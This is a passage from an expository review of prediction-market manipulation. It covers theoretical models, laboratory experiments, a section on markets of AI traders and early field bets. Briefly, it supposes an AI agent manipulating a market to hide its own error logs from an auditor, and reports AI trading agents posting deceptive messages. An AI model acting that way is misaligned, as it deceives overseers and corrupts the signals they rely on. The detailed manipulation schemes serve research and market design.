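Even with the push of 15 cents, the price is slightly more accurate on average than it would be without the rival. The average squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.04 when nobody studies the agent. The rival increases this error only if its target is more than 33 cents from what others expected, which happens about one time in 18. The rival helps less if someone would have been informed anyway. For example, if the only possible informed trader is an engineer who learned about the agent for free from its error logs,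 average accuracy is the same with or without the rival, and the rival makes the price less accurate in about a third of cases.

If a company knows no more about the rival's target than the traders do, it should use the ex ante average to decide whether to rely on such a market, even if it will use the market only once. A large distortion discovered afterwards does not refute the theory. The average can still mislead if the biggest errors come when errors do the most harm, as in Hanson's terrorism example.

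### What the result assumes

Hanson and Oprea list their model's assumptions. Traders are risk-neutral, have unlimited budgets and pay no trading costs. The contract's value and the errors in traders' information follow normal distributions. Everyone who can buy information buys some, and nobody gets hints about what the others have learned. Traders may make mistakes, but the more money a mistake would lose them, the less often they make it. There is one rational manipulator with a quadratic preference, and everyone knows how strong that preference is.

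The claim that the average target has no effect depends most on what the other traders know about the manipulator. To subtract the right number of contracts, the market maker needs to know both the average target and *w*. If it wrongly thought *w* was 1,000, it would subtract 200 contracts when the rival was likely to buy more, and it would treat the excess as news about the agent. If traders were merely unsure of *w*, even a target that everyone knew would add noise, because they could not tell how large an order to expect. With a new kind of trader such as an AI agent, people can guess that it wants to be deployed, but they may have little idea how much it would spend to achieve that. In the model of Chen, Gao and colleagues, trust between traders breaks down when they are unsure whether a strong outside motive exists at all. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large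 biased trader among people who partly follow the price instead of discounting it.

Risk neutrality and unlimited budgets matter even when information is free. When the noise doubles, accuracy stays the same only because the informed trader doubles their orders. If they could afford only their usual orders, doubling the noise in the example would raise the remaining variance from 0.02 to 0.032, so a manipulator would make the price less accurate on average. Kyle notes that the result also fails if the insider is risk-averse. Hanson argues that the money can come from a few rich traders or from many with little money each, but accepts that manipulation could be a problem if all the traders were very risk-averse.

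For accuracy to improve, traders must also be able to earn back what they spend on research. Trading costs reduce that return, and in some markets it is zero even without them. *Risk Neutral Investors Do Not Acquire Information* (Muendler, 2005) considers a market where each investor takes the price as given. In equilibrium, a risky stock and a safe bond offer a risk-neutral investor the same expected return, so the investor will not pay to learn more about the stock. Kyle's informed trader, by contrast, can profit because the noise orders hide the trader's information and because the trader limits the size of their own order to avoid moving the price too far.

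With different assumptions, a manipulator may have no effect on accuracy at all. Yan and Van Roy (2008), in *Reputation Markets*, model a market for rating online content, where a contract pays according to the advertising revenue per view that the content later earns. The traders are risk-averse and individually too small to move the price, and each decides whether to pay a cost *c* for information. The manipulator gains in proportion to the rating. In equilibrium, traders who pay are exactly as well off as those who don't, which requires that

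(typical error of someone who sees only the price)/(typical error of someone who has paid) = exp(*ac*)

where *a* measures how strongly the traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, relying on the price alone makes the typical error about 5 percent larger. The manipulator does not appear in the formula. When traders become less certain of its motive, just enough of them pay for information to cancel the added noise.

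Yan and Van Roy also find that their market has no equilibrium without a manipulator, or if everyone knows the manipulator's exact motive. The price would then reveal everything the informed traders had paid to learn, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and buying information would be worthwhile. Their model has no ordinary noise traders, so only uncertainty about the manipulator makes information worth buying.

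## When can a manipulator outlast or fool the other traders?

The traders in Hanson and Oprea's model have unlimited money, and they know how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. Real traders can run out of money, and they often don't know whether the person they are trading with is well informed or trying to mislead them. Either problem can let a manipulator keep a price wrong for a long time, and in some models the manipulator also makes a profit.

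### When correcting traders run out of money

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Textbooks describe it as a certain profit that requires no capital, but *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that even the simplest real case requires cash. Suppose a trader buys a contract for German bonds in London at 240,000 marks and sells an identical one in Frankfurt at 245,000. The two prices must eventually meet, so the trader will gain 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately charges the trader 5,000 marks. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss.

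Most arbitrage specialists manage other people's money. Clients who don't understand the strategy see only that it has lost money, and they may withdraw their funds just as the opportunity gets better.

Shleifer and Vishny model this with one unit of an asset that is certain to be worth $1 at the end. Its price is the total amount spent on it. Pessimistic noise traders first spend 70 cents, and specialists who know the true value spend all 20 cents they manage, so the price is 90 cents. The noise traders then become more pessimistic and spend only 60 cents. The specialists' holding loses 15 percent of its value and their clients withdraw some of the rest, which shrinks their funds by 18 percent to 16.4 cents. The price falls to 76.4 cents, rather than the 80 cents it would have been if the specialists could have restored their funds to 20 cents. They sell about 4 percent of their holding,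 even though each dollar invested at this price would earn 31 percent.

Specialists who foresee this hold some cash back, which weakens the correction from the start. In the same example, they hold cash back whenever the chance of a second fall is above 35 percent. At 50 percent, they invest only 17.4 of their 20 cents, so the first price is 87.4 cents instead of 90.

A manipulator with enough money could cause the second fall on purpose. Suppose the rival firm has pushed the failure contract from 30 cents to 60, and a fund bets against it by buying "no" contracts at 40 cents. If the rival then pushes the price to 75, the fund's contracts are worth 25 cents and it has lost more than a third of its investment on paper. A trader who bought the contracts entirely with their own money can ignore this and wait for the audit. A fund that has borrowed, or whose clients can withdraw their money,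 may have to sell, and its sales push the price of the failure contract even higher.

Shleifer and Vishny accept that traders with independent money could step in and make these forced sales unnecessary. They doubt that enough would do so after a very large shock, because most specialists in that market have already committed their money and outsiders lack the knowledge to replace them.

### A large trader in a simulated market

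*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* uses a simulation to study how much money a manipulator needs. The market has 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a much richer trader with a fixed and mistaken belief about the contract's value. In each round, every ordinary trader receives a noisy signal of the true value and updates their belief:

new belief = (1 − *s*) × signal + *s* × old belief

Here *s* is the trader's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The traders then place orders that depend on their beliefs, their money and their dislike of risk, and the price moves towards the side with more orders:

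new price = old price + *λ* × (buy orders − sell orders)/(all orders)

where *λ* is the largest possible step. A trader with logarithmic preferences, money *B* and belief *V*, who holds no contracts yet, orders *B*(*V* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)) contracts at price *m*. Twice as much money therefore means an order twice as large. The price settles where the orders cancel out, which is at the average belief weighted by money. If the ordinary traders are right on average, then

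error in the price = whale's share of all the money × error in the whale's belief

Suppose the true probability of failure is 30 percent and the rival bets as if it were 60 percent. With a tenth of the money in the market, the rival raises the price by 3 cents. To reach the company's threshold of 50 cents, it would need two thirds of the money. But a manipulator doesn't have to bet in line with any belief. If the rival bets everything it has on failure, as if failure were certain, it needs only 29 percent of the money.

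In the simulations, the whale needed about 40 percent of all the money, or 67 times as much as the average ordinary trader, to cause a meaningful error. That threshold is not a general safety margin, and according to the paper it will probably vary with the settings. The simulated whale overvalued the contract by 10 cents, so according to the formula, even 40 percent of the money moves the price by only 4 cents. A whale that bet as if the contract were worth 40 cents too much could move the price by the same amount with 10 percent of the money.

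Errors last longer when traders learn slowly. When ordinary traders are misled, a fraction *s* of their error remains after each round. With *s* at 0.3, the simulation's usual average, almost none of the error is left after five rounds. With *s* at 0.9, more than a third is left after ten. In simulations without a whale, the market price stayed close to the true value until average stubbornness rose above 0.8.

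The paper also lets traders herd by averaging the market price, with weight *h*, and the belief they would otherwise hold, with weight 1 − *h*. In simulations where a whale held 30 percent of the money, small and moderate amounts of herding had little effect on how fast the price recovered. The price recovered more slowly and oscillated when traders relied on it entirely.

Herding should also change where the price settles while the whale keeps betting. If the traders aren't stubborn, the two rules together imply that

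error in the price = *ρ* × (error in the whale's belief)/(1 − (1 − *ρ*)*h*)

where *ρ* is the whale's share of the money. A rival with a tenth of the money that bets as if the probability were 60 percent raises the price to 33 cents if nobody herds, to about 35 if *h* is 0.5, and to about 46 if *h* is 0.9. If *h* is 1, the price goes all the way to 60, because the other traders agree with every price and never bet against it.

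Correcting the price was still profitable in the simulated market. Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present, whatever its share of the money, but they didn't have enough money or appetite for risk to remove the whole error.

### When the other traders don't know the motive

A manipulator with little money can still succeed if other traders think its trades contain information. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, analyses a market with two traders and an LMSR market maker. Its motivating example is a market on whether flu will be widespread. A vaccine maker trades first, another trader follows, and a health agency uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. Each trader has private evidence, either strong or weak, and everyone knows that the vaccine maker gains from a high final price.

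In one of the paper's numerical examples, the vaccine maker's evidence on its own implies a probability of 64 percent if the evidence is strong and 54 percent if it is weak. Convincing the second trader that the evidence is strong raises the final price by 10 cents. If *b* = 1,000 and the vaccine maker gains $10 for every extra cent, being believed is worth $100. With weak evidence, moving the price to 64 cents instead of 54 costs the vaccine maker $21 on average, so it would bluff. The second trader knows this and so can't trust a price of 64 cents.

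If the evidence is strong, the vaccine maker can prove it by moving the price to about 75 cents. A bluff at that price would cost $100, which is all the bluffer could gain from it. With strong evidence, the same move costs only $28, because the price is closer to what the evidence implies. The second trader can therefore conclude that the evidence is strong and set a final price that uses what both of them know. The $28 that the vaccine maker gives up becomes extra profit for the second trader. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take costly courses to show employers their ability, because the same courses would be too costly for less able workers.

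This works only if a trader with strong evidence is willing to push the price at least as high as a bluffer would. In the example, the trader with strong evidence would go up to 83 cents and the bluffer up to 75 cents. Chen and colleagues prove that the condition always holds when the two traders' evidence is independent, and that the price can't fully reveal the evidence when the condition fails.

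It can fail by a wide margin. In another of their examples, flu is rare, and nearly always either the vaccine maker or the second trader has strong evidence and the other has weak evidence. An epidemic is certain only if both have strong evidence. With one choice of numbers, a vaccine maker with weak evidence is 98 percent sure that the second trader's evidence is strong, so a successful bluff would probably raise the final price from 2 cents to $1. A vaccine maker with strong evidence expects to gain much less from being believed, because the second trader's evidence is probably weak. It would raise the price to no more than 12 cents to show that its evidence is strong, while the bluffer would raise it to about 66 cents.

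A trader who could prove that its evidence is strong may still not do so. In the flu example with limits of 83 and 75 cents, suppose the second trader treats every price except 64 as a sign of weak evidence. The vaccine maker then chooses 64 whether its evidence is strong or weak, so the second trader learns nothing from the vaccine maker's trade. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the more informative outcome. One is that a sensible trader wouldn't suspect a bluff at a price where bluffing couldn't be profitable.

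All of this requires everyone to know about the vaccine maker's motive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the first trader gains from a high price and a 90 percent chance that they care only about trading profit. A first trader with strong evidence and no outside motive moves the price to 64 cents and has no reason to pay $28 extra to prove that their evidence is strong. A vaccine maker with weak evidence can then also move the price to 64 cents and be mistaken for that trader. Chen and colleagues show that some information is lost in this way whenever the motive is uncertain and strong enough to make the bluff worthwhile, however small the chance that the motive exists.

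Huang and Shoham reach a similar conclusion about a manipulator who has no information and doesn't care about losses. Their example is an assistant professor who, before a tenure decision, wants a market to predict many citations for a paper. If the next trader knows what the professor is doing, they ignore the trade. If the next trader suspects nothing, the professor can imitate someone with the strongest possible evidence, and the trader will believe it. If the next trader is unsure, always claiming the strongest evidence may not work, because such evidence is rare and the claim would look suspicious. In that case, the professor does best by choosing at random among several strong claims.

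### When traders learn from the price

Traders can follow a false price even when they are rational. Mendel and Shleifer (2010), in *Chasing Noise*, model a market with a few insiders who have valuable information, a few noise traders, and a large majority of outsiders who are rational but see only the price. When the price rises, an outsider wants to buy if insiders caused the rise and sell if noise traders did. Outsiders cannot tell which group caused it, so they buy if insiders' information usually moves the price more than noise traders' mistakes do.

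In one numerical example, noise traders make up 5 percent of the market, and their typical mistake is a tenth as large as a typical piece of inside information. If there are no insiders, the outsiders know that every price change comes from a mistake and bet against it, so a mistake of 10 cents moves the price by only half a cent. If insiders make up 1 percent of the market, the same mistake moves the price by 23 cents, because the outsiders take the price change for a sign of inside information and buy, and there are too few insiders to stop them. With 20 percent insiders, the effect falls to about 1 cent.

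The outsiders act reasonably, since on average they trade in the same direction as the insiders. With 1 percent insiders, the price reflects inside information very closely (the squared correlation is 0.94, compared with zero when there are no insiders). As in Hanson and Oprea's model, the price can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a particular case. Mendel and Shleifer suggest that this happened in the spring of 2007, when insurance against bond defaults was very cheap shortly before the financial crisis. Sophisticated investors may have taken the low price as evidence that the risk was small.

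A manipulator can exploit traders' trust in a market that has usually been right. When the price suddenly rises, other traders have good reason to think that a buyer has information they lack. If they buy too, they push the price further up instead of bringing it back down.

The manipulator can even profit by selling to traders who follow their lead. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) proves that even when everyone behaves rationally, a trader with no information can make money just by buying and then selling shares, as long as other investors think the trader might be informed. This is called trade-based manipulation, and it doesn't require false rumours or control over the company.

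In an LMSR market, the rival can profit from pushing up the price if other traders follow. With *b* = 1,000, it can raise the failure contract from 30 cents to 50 by buying 847 contracts for $336. If nobody else trades, it can sell them back for exactly $336. But if other traders think the buyer has seen damaging test results and raise the price to 60 cents, the rival can sell its contracts for about $420, a profit of more than $80. The sale lowers the price to 39 cents. If the true probability is still 30 percent, the followers can expect to lose about $100. Most of that goes to the rival, and the rest goes to whoever brings the price from 39 cents back to 30.

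The scheme works only if the followers are right often enough. If most unexplained purchases came from manipulators, other traders would learn to bet against those purchases. Insiders can use the scheme too. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2002) argues that traders with real information sometimes have a reason to trade in the wrong direction to mislead the market. An engineer who knows the agent is reliable could buy failure contracts first, then bet against failure at a better price.

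Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, describe another way to profit. People who sell shares often need cash at once, while uninformed buyers can usually choose when to trade and tend to trade together. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price more. A manipulator can then buy, raising the price a lot, and sell again without lowering it as much. This is less likely to work in a prediction market, where buying "no" has the same effect as selling "yes" and people can enter on either side.

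These profits remove one of the main protections against manipulation. In the earlier examples, the manipulator's losses paid other people to correct the price. A manipulator who profits doesn't run out of money and can repeat the scheme until other traders stop following.

### Limits on trades and positions

Huang and Shoham propose that traders take turns and that each be allowed to move the price by at most a fixed amount per turn. A trader who moves the price by less than the limit reveals their belief to the others. A manipulator who imitates someone with extreme evidence will usually keep pushing the price after the honest traders have stopped, so the market should close once all traders but one have revealed their beliefs.

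Huang and Shoham tested the rule in simulations with two to four traders, one of whom was a manipulator that the others didn't suspect. In the best cases, closing the market early reduced the error to about a tenth of what it would have been with continued trading. With two traders and small enough limits, the manipulator was the last to finish more than 80 percent of the time in most settings, compared with 50 percent without a limit. When the manipulator finished earlier, closing the market early did almost no harm.

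But the limit also slows honest information. Suppose the limit is 5 cents per turn and an engineer discovers that the agent's true probability of failure is 60 percent. Even if nobody trades against the engineer, raising the price from 30 cents to 60 takes six turns. If the company meets after three turns, the price is 45 cents, which is below its threshold, and it deploys an agent that will probably fail. In the simulations, the number of rounds rose exponentially as the limit shrank, though the best limits often required fewer than ten rounds.

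Lowering the limit doesn't always make the price more accurate either. If the limit is too small, honest traders may need several turns before their trades reveal anything, and the manipulator can use those turns to spread false information. The price may also go up and down forever without reaching the right value. Huang and Shoham prove that this can't happen among honest traders if the limit is large enough.

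The rule also works badly when honest traders have extreme evidence, because they then behave much like the manipulator. An engineer who alone knows that the agent is hopeless would be the last trader still pushing the price, and the market would close before the price reflected everything the engineer knew. This loss was negligible in the simulations without a manipulator, but Huang and Shoham attribute that mostly to the distributions they used, in which extreme evidence was rare.

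Exchanges more often cap how much each person can bet. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, PredictIt, a US exchange for political bets, capped bets at $3,500 per market in 2025. Kalshi sets a separate limit for each contract, and in October 2024 it advertised individual trades of up to $7 million per contract and up to $100 million for companies and investment firms. Polymarket has no binding cap per trader. The paper recommends that regulators consider limiting order sizes or budgets, particularly for elections.

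Suppose 100 ordinary traders have $1,000 each and a whale has $67,000, which is 40 percent of the total. If the whale's belief is 30 cents too high and everyone else is right, the formula for the whale gives a price that is 12 cents too high. A cap of $3,500 reduces the whale's share to about 3 percent and the error to 1 cent. But if the whale is right and everyone else is 30 cents too high, the cap increases the error from 18 cents to 29. A cap improves accuracy only if rich traders are more likely to be biased than to be unusually well informed, and no one can tell which they are from the size of a bet.

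Caps also affect how many people it takes to correct a price. In an LMSR market with *b* = 1,000 and a $500 cap on each trader's spending, a single manipulator can raise the price from 30 cents to about 58. One trader who spends $500 correcting it can bring it back only to about 35 cents, so returning it to 30 takes a second trader. Needing two traders is not a problem in a busy market, but it may be if only one engineer knows the truth.

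Both kinds of limit also require the exchange to know who is trading. A manipulator with 20 accounts can take 20 turns or hold 20 times the cap, while a trader who follows the rules can't. Checking identities would prevent this. If the exchange also disclosed which traders had a stake in the decision, other traders could discount their trades, as they do in the models of Chen and colleagues and of Huang and Shoham. But this disclosure could drive away people with sensitive information, as Stiglitz warned.

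## What have laboratory markets shown?

In the models, a manipulator's success depends on how much money it has, whether it minds losing that money, and what the other traders know about its aims. Researchers can set all three in a laboratory. They also know what each contract is worth and how the same kind of market behaves without a manipulator, so they can measure the manipulator's effect directly. The traders are mostly students, who trade for a few minutes at a time for modest sums.

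### Traders paid for a high price

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports an early test, with eight sessions of 12 traders each. The asset could take one of three values, and each trader learned one that was not the true value. No trader knew the true value, but together they had enough information to work it out. In half of the sessions, six of the 12 traders also earned more if the median price was high, and everyone knew this.

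These six traders bid higher, as expected. The others allowed for the bias and accepted lower prices than traders did in the ordinary sessions (a median of 55, compared with 60.9). The study found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two kinds of session, as the theory predicts when traders know which way a manipulator will try to move the price.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prices tracked the true value poorly even without manipulators, so there was little accuracy to lose. With only four sessions of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a sizeable effect. The manipulators also had a reason to hold back, as Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) point out in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. All six gained from a high price no matter who paid for it, so each would have preferred to leave the expensive buying to the other five.

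### Observers who have to read the market

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) hid the direction in which manipulators wanted to move the price and added observers who used the price. Eight traders exchanged tickets that paid either 100 or 0. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three, so if six of the eight clues pointed to 100, the probability of 100 was 94 percent. Five observers with no clues watched the trading and guessed the outcome. In some sessions, four of the traders had a target of 0 or 100, unrelated to the true payout, and earned a larger bonus the more observers guessed that target.

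The average price rose by 7 points when the target was 100 and did not change when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

Those observers saw every bid and ask as it arrived, but most people who look up a market price don't. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, showed new observers little more than the history of trade prices from the same markets. The table gives their regression estimates of how often an observer chose the outcome that the clues supported when six of the eight clues agreed.

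| What the observer saw | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, ask and trade | 74% | 68% |
| Mainly past trade prices | 69% | 53% |

When manipulators were in the market, observers who saw mainly past prices did hardly better than a coin flip. Tila and Porter suggest this was because the manipulators had changed the bids and asks more than the trade prices, so someone who saw only the prices missed signs of the manipulation.

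The regression also partly contradicts the original conclusion. The drop from 74 to 68 percent is statistically significant, so manipulators seem to have done some harm even to the observers who saw everything.

### A robot that buys and then sells

Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, replaced the human manipulator with a program. They ran 36 sessions in which 12 students traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525. In half of the sessions, the program bought ten of the students' 48 shares early in each round and sold them again before the end. It had no information about the asset's value and traded without regard to profit. The students knew that an uninformed program was trading, but not what it would do.

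The robot had no detectable effect on the last price of a round. It raised the average price in only one of the nine situations tested, where the asset was worth 125 and four students knew this for certain. In that situation, the average price was 303 with the robot and 234 without it. Veiga and Vorsatz think that the other students mistook the robot's purchases for those of an insider, which is easier to do when some insiders are certain of the value.

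With nine comparisons, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. But Veiga and Vorsatz had seen a similar effect in an earlier experiment with two possible values and half as many shares per student. There, the robot raised even the final price when the asset's value was low.

In both experiments, students could not sell shares they did not own. Insiders who had sold all their shares could therefore do nothing more to lower a price that was too high. In a prediction market, they could have kept betting against it by buying "no" contracts.

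The robot also made money. It earned an average of 1,391 to 1,502 per round, depending on how much the students knew, while someone who never traded would have earned 1,367. The differences are small and not all are statistically significant, but they are consistent with Allen and Gale's argument that a trader with no information can profit just by buying and then selling.

### A price that counts only at the close

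A manipulator doesn't always need a false price to last. In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied markets in which only the final price mattered to the manipulator. Fund managers have this motive when their fees depend on closing prices. In one version of the experiment, one of the 12 traders secretly became the manipulator in half of the trading periods. That trader earned 15 times the gap between the closing price and the median price, and gains and losses on trades did not count. The other traders knew that a manipulator would want a high close, but not whether one was present.

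The asset was worth 20, 40 or 80. With a manipulator, prices were about 5 units further from the true value on average, and about 10 units further in the last ten seconds. Manipulators tended to sell in the middle of the period to raise cash, and many then bought heavily just before the close. There was some evidence that other traders offered extra shares at the end to take advantage of this, but too few to stop it. A manipulator with about a twelfth of the market's resources succeeded because the others had only seconds to respond.

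When manipulation was possible but no manipulator was present, prices were about as accurate as usual, but the spread, normally about 20 percent of the price, widened by 8 to 10 percentage points. Traders who suspect that an order is misleading have reason to quote more cautious prices. When a manipulator was present, traders guessed correctly only 49 percent of the time.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš then added a penalty. If at least eight of the other 11 traders suspected manipulation, the manipulator's profit became a loss of the same size. About a fifth of potential manipulators decided not to trade, and the rest bought less aggressively. Prices became about as accurate as in markets without manipulation, but the penalty did not restore the other traders' confidence, and the spread stayed wide.

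### A rich manipulator who knows the truth

Deck, Lin and Porter thought that earlier experiments had tested rather weak manipulators, so they gave theirs advantages. They used the same kind of clues as Oprea and colleagues. Eight traders had 300 units of money each. The manipulator had 1,200, a third of the total, and knew the outcome in advance. Observers divided 100 units between the two outcomes, and the manipulator's pay depended only on how much the observers put on the wrong one. Deck and colleagues compare this manipulator to a terrorist who has planned an attack and wants the security forces to look elsewhere. An AI agent that had seen its own error logs and wanted to hide them from an auditor would be in a similar position.

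Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69. It was 0.59 in a session where the traders had 50% more money, so the extra money alone did little harm. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price contained almost no information. The manipulators mostly kept prices close to 50, whatever the truth was. Observers with experience of earlier sessions then did no better than chance. Inexperienced observers did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

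The bids and asks still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the bids and asks, because they often accepted other traders' offers. Deck and colleagues therefore advise forecasters who suspect manipulation to look at the number of standing bids minus the number of standing asks.

| Average bids minus asks | Ticket worth 0 | Ticket worth 100 |
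|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Manipulator | −4.0 | −1.9 |

The number was higher when the ticket was worth 100, with or without a manipulator. But a reading of −1.9 suggested that the ticket was worth 0 in an ordinary market and 100 in a manipulated one, so an observer would have to know which kind of market it was. Trading volume helps distinguish them, since periods with a manipulator had about 26 trades and the others about 16. Deck and colleagues also ask whether a cleverer manipulator would start to distort the bids and asks once people relied on them.

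The manipulators had no reason to care about trading profits, but they profited in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, and knowing the outcome may have helped them. The ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average, so they were not making money from these manipulators by correcting the price.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one session per condition. The 30 observers in the manipulation session all watched the same eight traders, and a different group of traders might have resisted better. The experiment shows that a manipulator can destroy a market's information, but not how often this would happen.

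### When people stop trusting the price

A price is useful only if the people who make decisions believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested this in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* with 196 markets, each with eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and traders bought and sold a security for each. The managers saw the trade prices and voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400, a wrong policy cost 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. Voting for a new policy therefore made sense only if a manager was at least 62.5 percent sure that it matched the true state.

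In some markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 if the managers chose a policy that the manipulators knew was wrong. In half of the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each market whether it had manipulators. In the other sessions, only the manipulators knew, and everyone else knew there was a 50 percent chance that the market had them.

| Market | Highest price matched the true state | Votes that followed the highest price |
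|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people were unsure | 68% | 58% |

Suspicion alone made managers use the prices less, although it did not make the prices a less reliable guide to the true state. In the second row, managers' votes were worth 237 on average, but following the highest price would have earned them 374.

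Some caution made sense, because managers in these sessions could not be sure which markets had manipulators. But if they had followed the highest price in every market, manipulated or not, they would have averaged 242, more than twice what the status quo paid. When manipulators were present, managers' votes were worth less than the status quo, partly because some managers voted for a policy despite prices that indicated against it. They could have done better by considering how far apart the prices were, because in manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the next one, the highest price was right 25 times out of 28.

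So a manipulator may not need to move a price. Someone who wants the insurance company to ignore its market's forecast could instead spread a rumour that the market is rigged. The experiment did not test rumours, but it shows that doubt is enough to make people disregard a good price. The managers also couldn't see the standing bids and asks, which had helped the observers in the experiments by Deck and colleagues and by Tila and Porter.

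This distrust may be partly a reaction to markets in general. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan describe a 2020 experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets outperformed group discussion when some participants had a reason to manipulate, but participants still said they trusted the groups more.

### Why the results differ

The six main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Manipulators | Did trading losses reduce their pay? | Did others know the direction? | Effect on prices |
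|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | 6 of 12 traders | Yes | Yes | No detectable loss of accuracy |
| Oprea and colleagues | 4 of 8 traders, with half the money | Yes | No | Up 7 points when the target was 100 |
| Veiga and Vorsatz | A robot that bought 10 of 48 shares | No | No | Last price unaffected |
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | 1 of 12 traders, with a twelfth of the money | No | Yes, but not whether one was present | Closing price off by 10 more units |
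| Deck and colleagues | 1 trader with a third of the money | No | No | Correlation with the best estimate near zero |
| *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* | 2 of 8 traders, with a quarter of the money | Yes, but the bonus was much larger | No | Highest price right less often |

The manipulators' share of the money can't explain the results by itself. Manipulators with half of the money did little damage in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, but a twelfth was enough to distort a closing price. A single manipulator may be more dangerous than several with the same total budget, because it can't rely on others to pay for the manipulation.

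Knowing which way a manipulator would push the price helped traders in the experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. That knowledge didn't protect the closing price, perhaps because traders were unsure whether a manipulator was present and had little time to act.

The explanation that best fits the results is how much the manipulators cared about losses. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, the bonus was at most 200 and each trader started with cash and tickets worth about 300, so expensive manipulation could easily cost more than it earned. In the experiment with managers, getting their preferred policy was worth 1,400 to the manipulators, who started with cash and securities worth only 250. The robot doesn't fit this pattern, since it traded regardless of losses and still had little effect. But before the round ended, it sold everything it had bought, which removed much of its pressure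 on the price.

These results are not proof, because Deck and colleagues changed the manipulator's money, knowledge and pay all at once. A much better test would change only whether manipulators bear their own losses. Deck and colleagues also did not determine what share of the money a manipulator needs to succeed.

### Markets with AI traders

Results from students may not apply to markets where programs trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared 19 human markets with markets of 20 copies of the same language model, run under the same rules, and concluded that the models do not trade as people do. It used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its markets had no manipulator. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) repeated the robot experiment with simulated traders whose psychological traits the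 researchers chose. The simulation can show the effects of those traits, but it can't test whether real AI traders have them.

Galanis came closer to testing manipulation in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three AI agents, each with part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, traded with an LMSR market maker. Galanis started the price at 30, 50 or 70 cents regardless of the answer, as if someone had pushed it before trading began. Across 1,772 markets, the starting price had no detectable effect on average. But it did matter on the hardest problems, where each agent had to reason about what the others knew about one another. The typical market on those problems gave the correct answer a probability of only 50 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent on the two easiest kinds. Agents that can't work out the answer have no good reason to move the price from where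 it started.

In some markets, the agents could also post public messages. They usually revealed much less in these than in their private notes, and some of the messages were deceptive, but allowing messages did not make the final prices less accurate.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier kinds of problem but not on the hardest, where they more often left the price near 50 cents instead of being confidently wrong. In all of these markets the push came only once, before trading began. A manipulator like the one in Deck and colleagues' experiment would keep trading against the agents and know the answer they were trying to work out.

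## What happened when people tried to move real markets?

In real markets, unlike in the laboratory, outsiders usually don't know who made a suspicious trade or why. The easiest field evidence to interpret therefore comes from economists who placed the bets themselves.

### Economists who placed the bets

In an experiment reported in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1998), Camerer bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse at a racetrack, later cancelled the bet at no cost, and compared the horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds. They also drew slightly more of other people's money to the chosen horse, but this net effect on other people's betting was close to zero and not statistically significant. A working paper on the experiment (Camerer, 1996) had concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for inside information. By 1998 Camerer thought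 that some did and some did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

The average result was less dramatic than people sometimes remember. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) quotes a law professor who recalled that other bettors "all started betting on the same horse".

Manipulation is also easier to resist at racetracks than in prediction markets. A winning bet at the track pays less when more people have backed the same horse, so an insider has good reason to wait until the last moment. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that a large early bet is therefore a poor sign of inside information. A winning prediction market contract pays a fixed sum no matter when it was bought, so a large early purchase is a more believable sign.

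One of the two tested such purchases at the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign, with 11 rounds of trades about ten days apart. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party to favour. The trades were made late in the evening, when few people were watching and a buyer could most easily be mistaken for someone with new information. They totalled $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading in the market.

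On average, the trades moved the contract's price by 4 percent in half an hour, or 2 cents on a 50-cent contract. Other traders undid half of this within two hours and all of it within twelve. Because the direction of the trades was random, real news was as likely to move the price against them as with them, so the average is a fair estimate of the trades' own effect.

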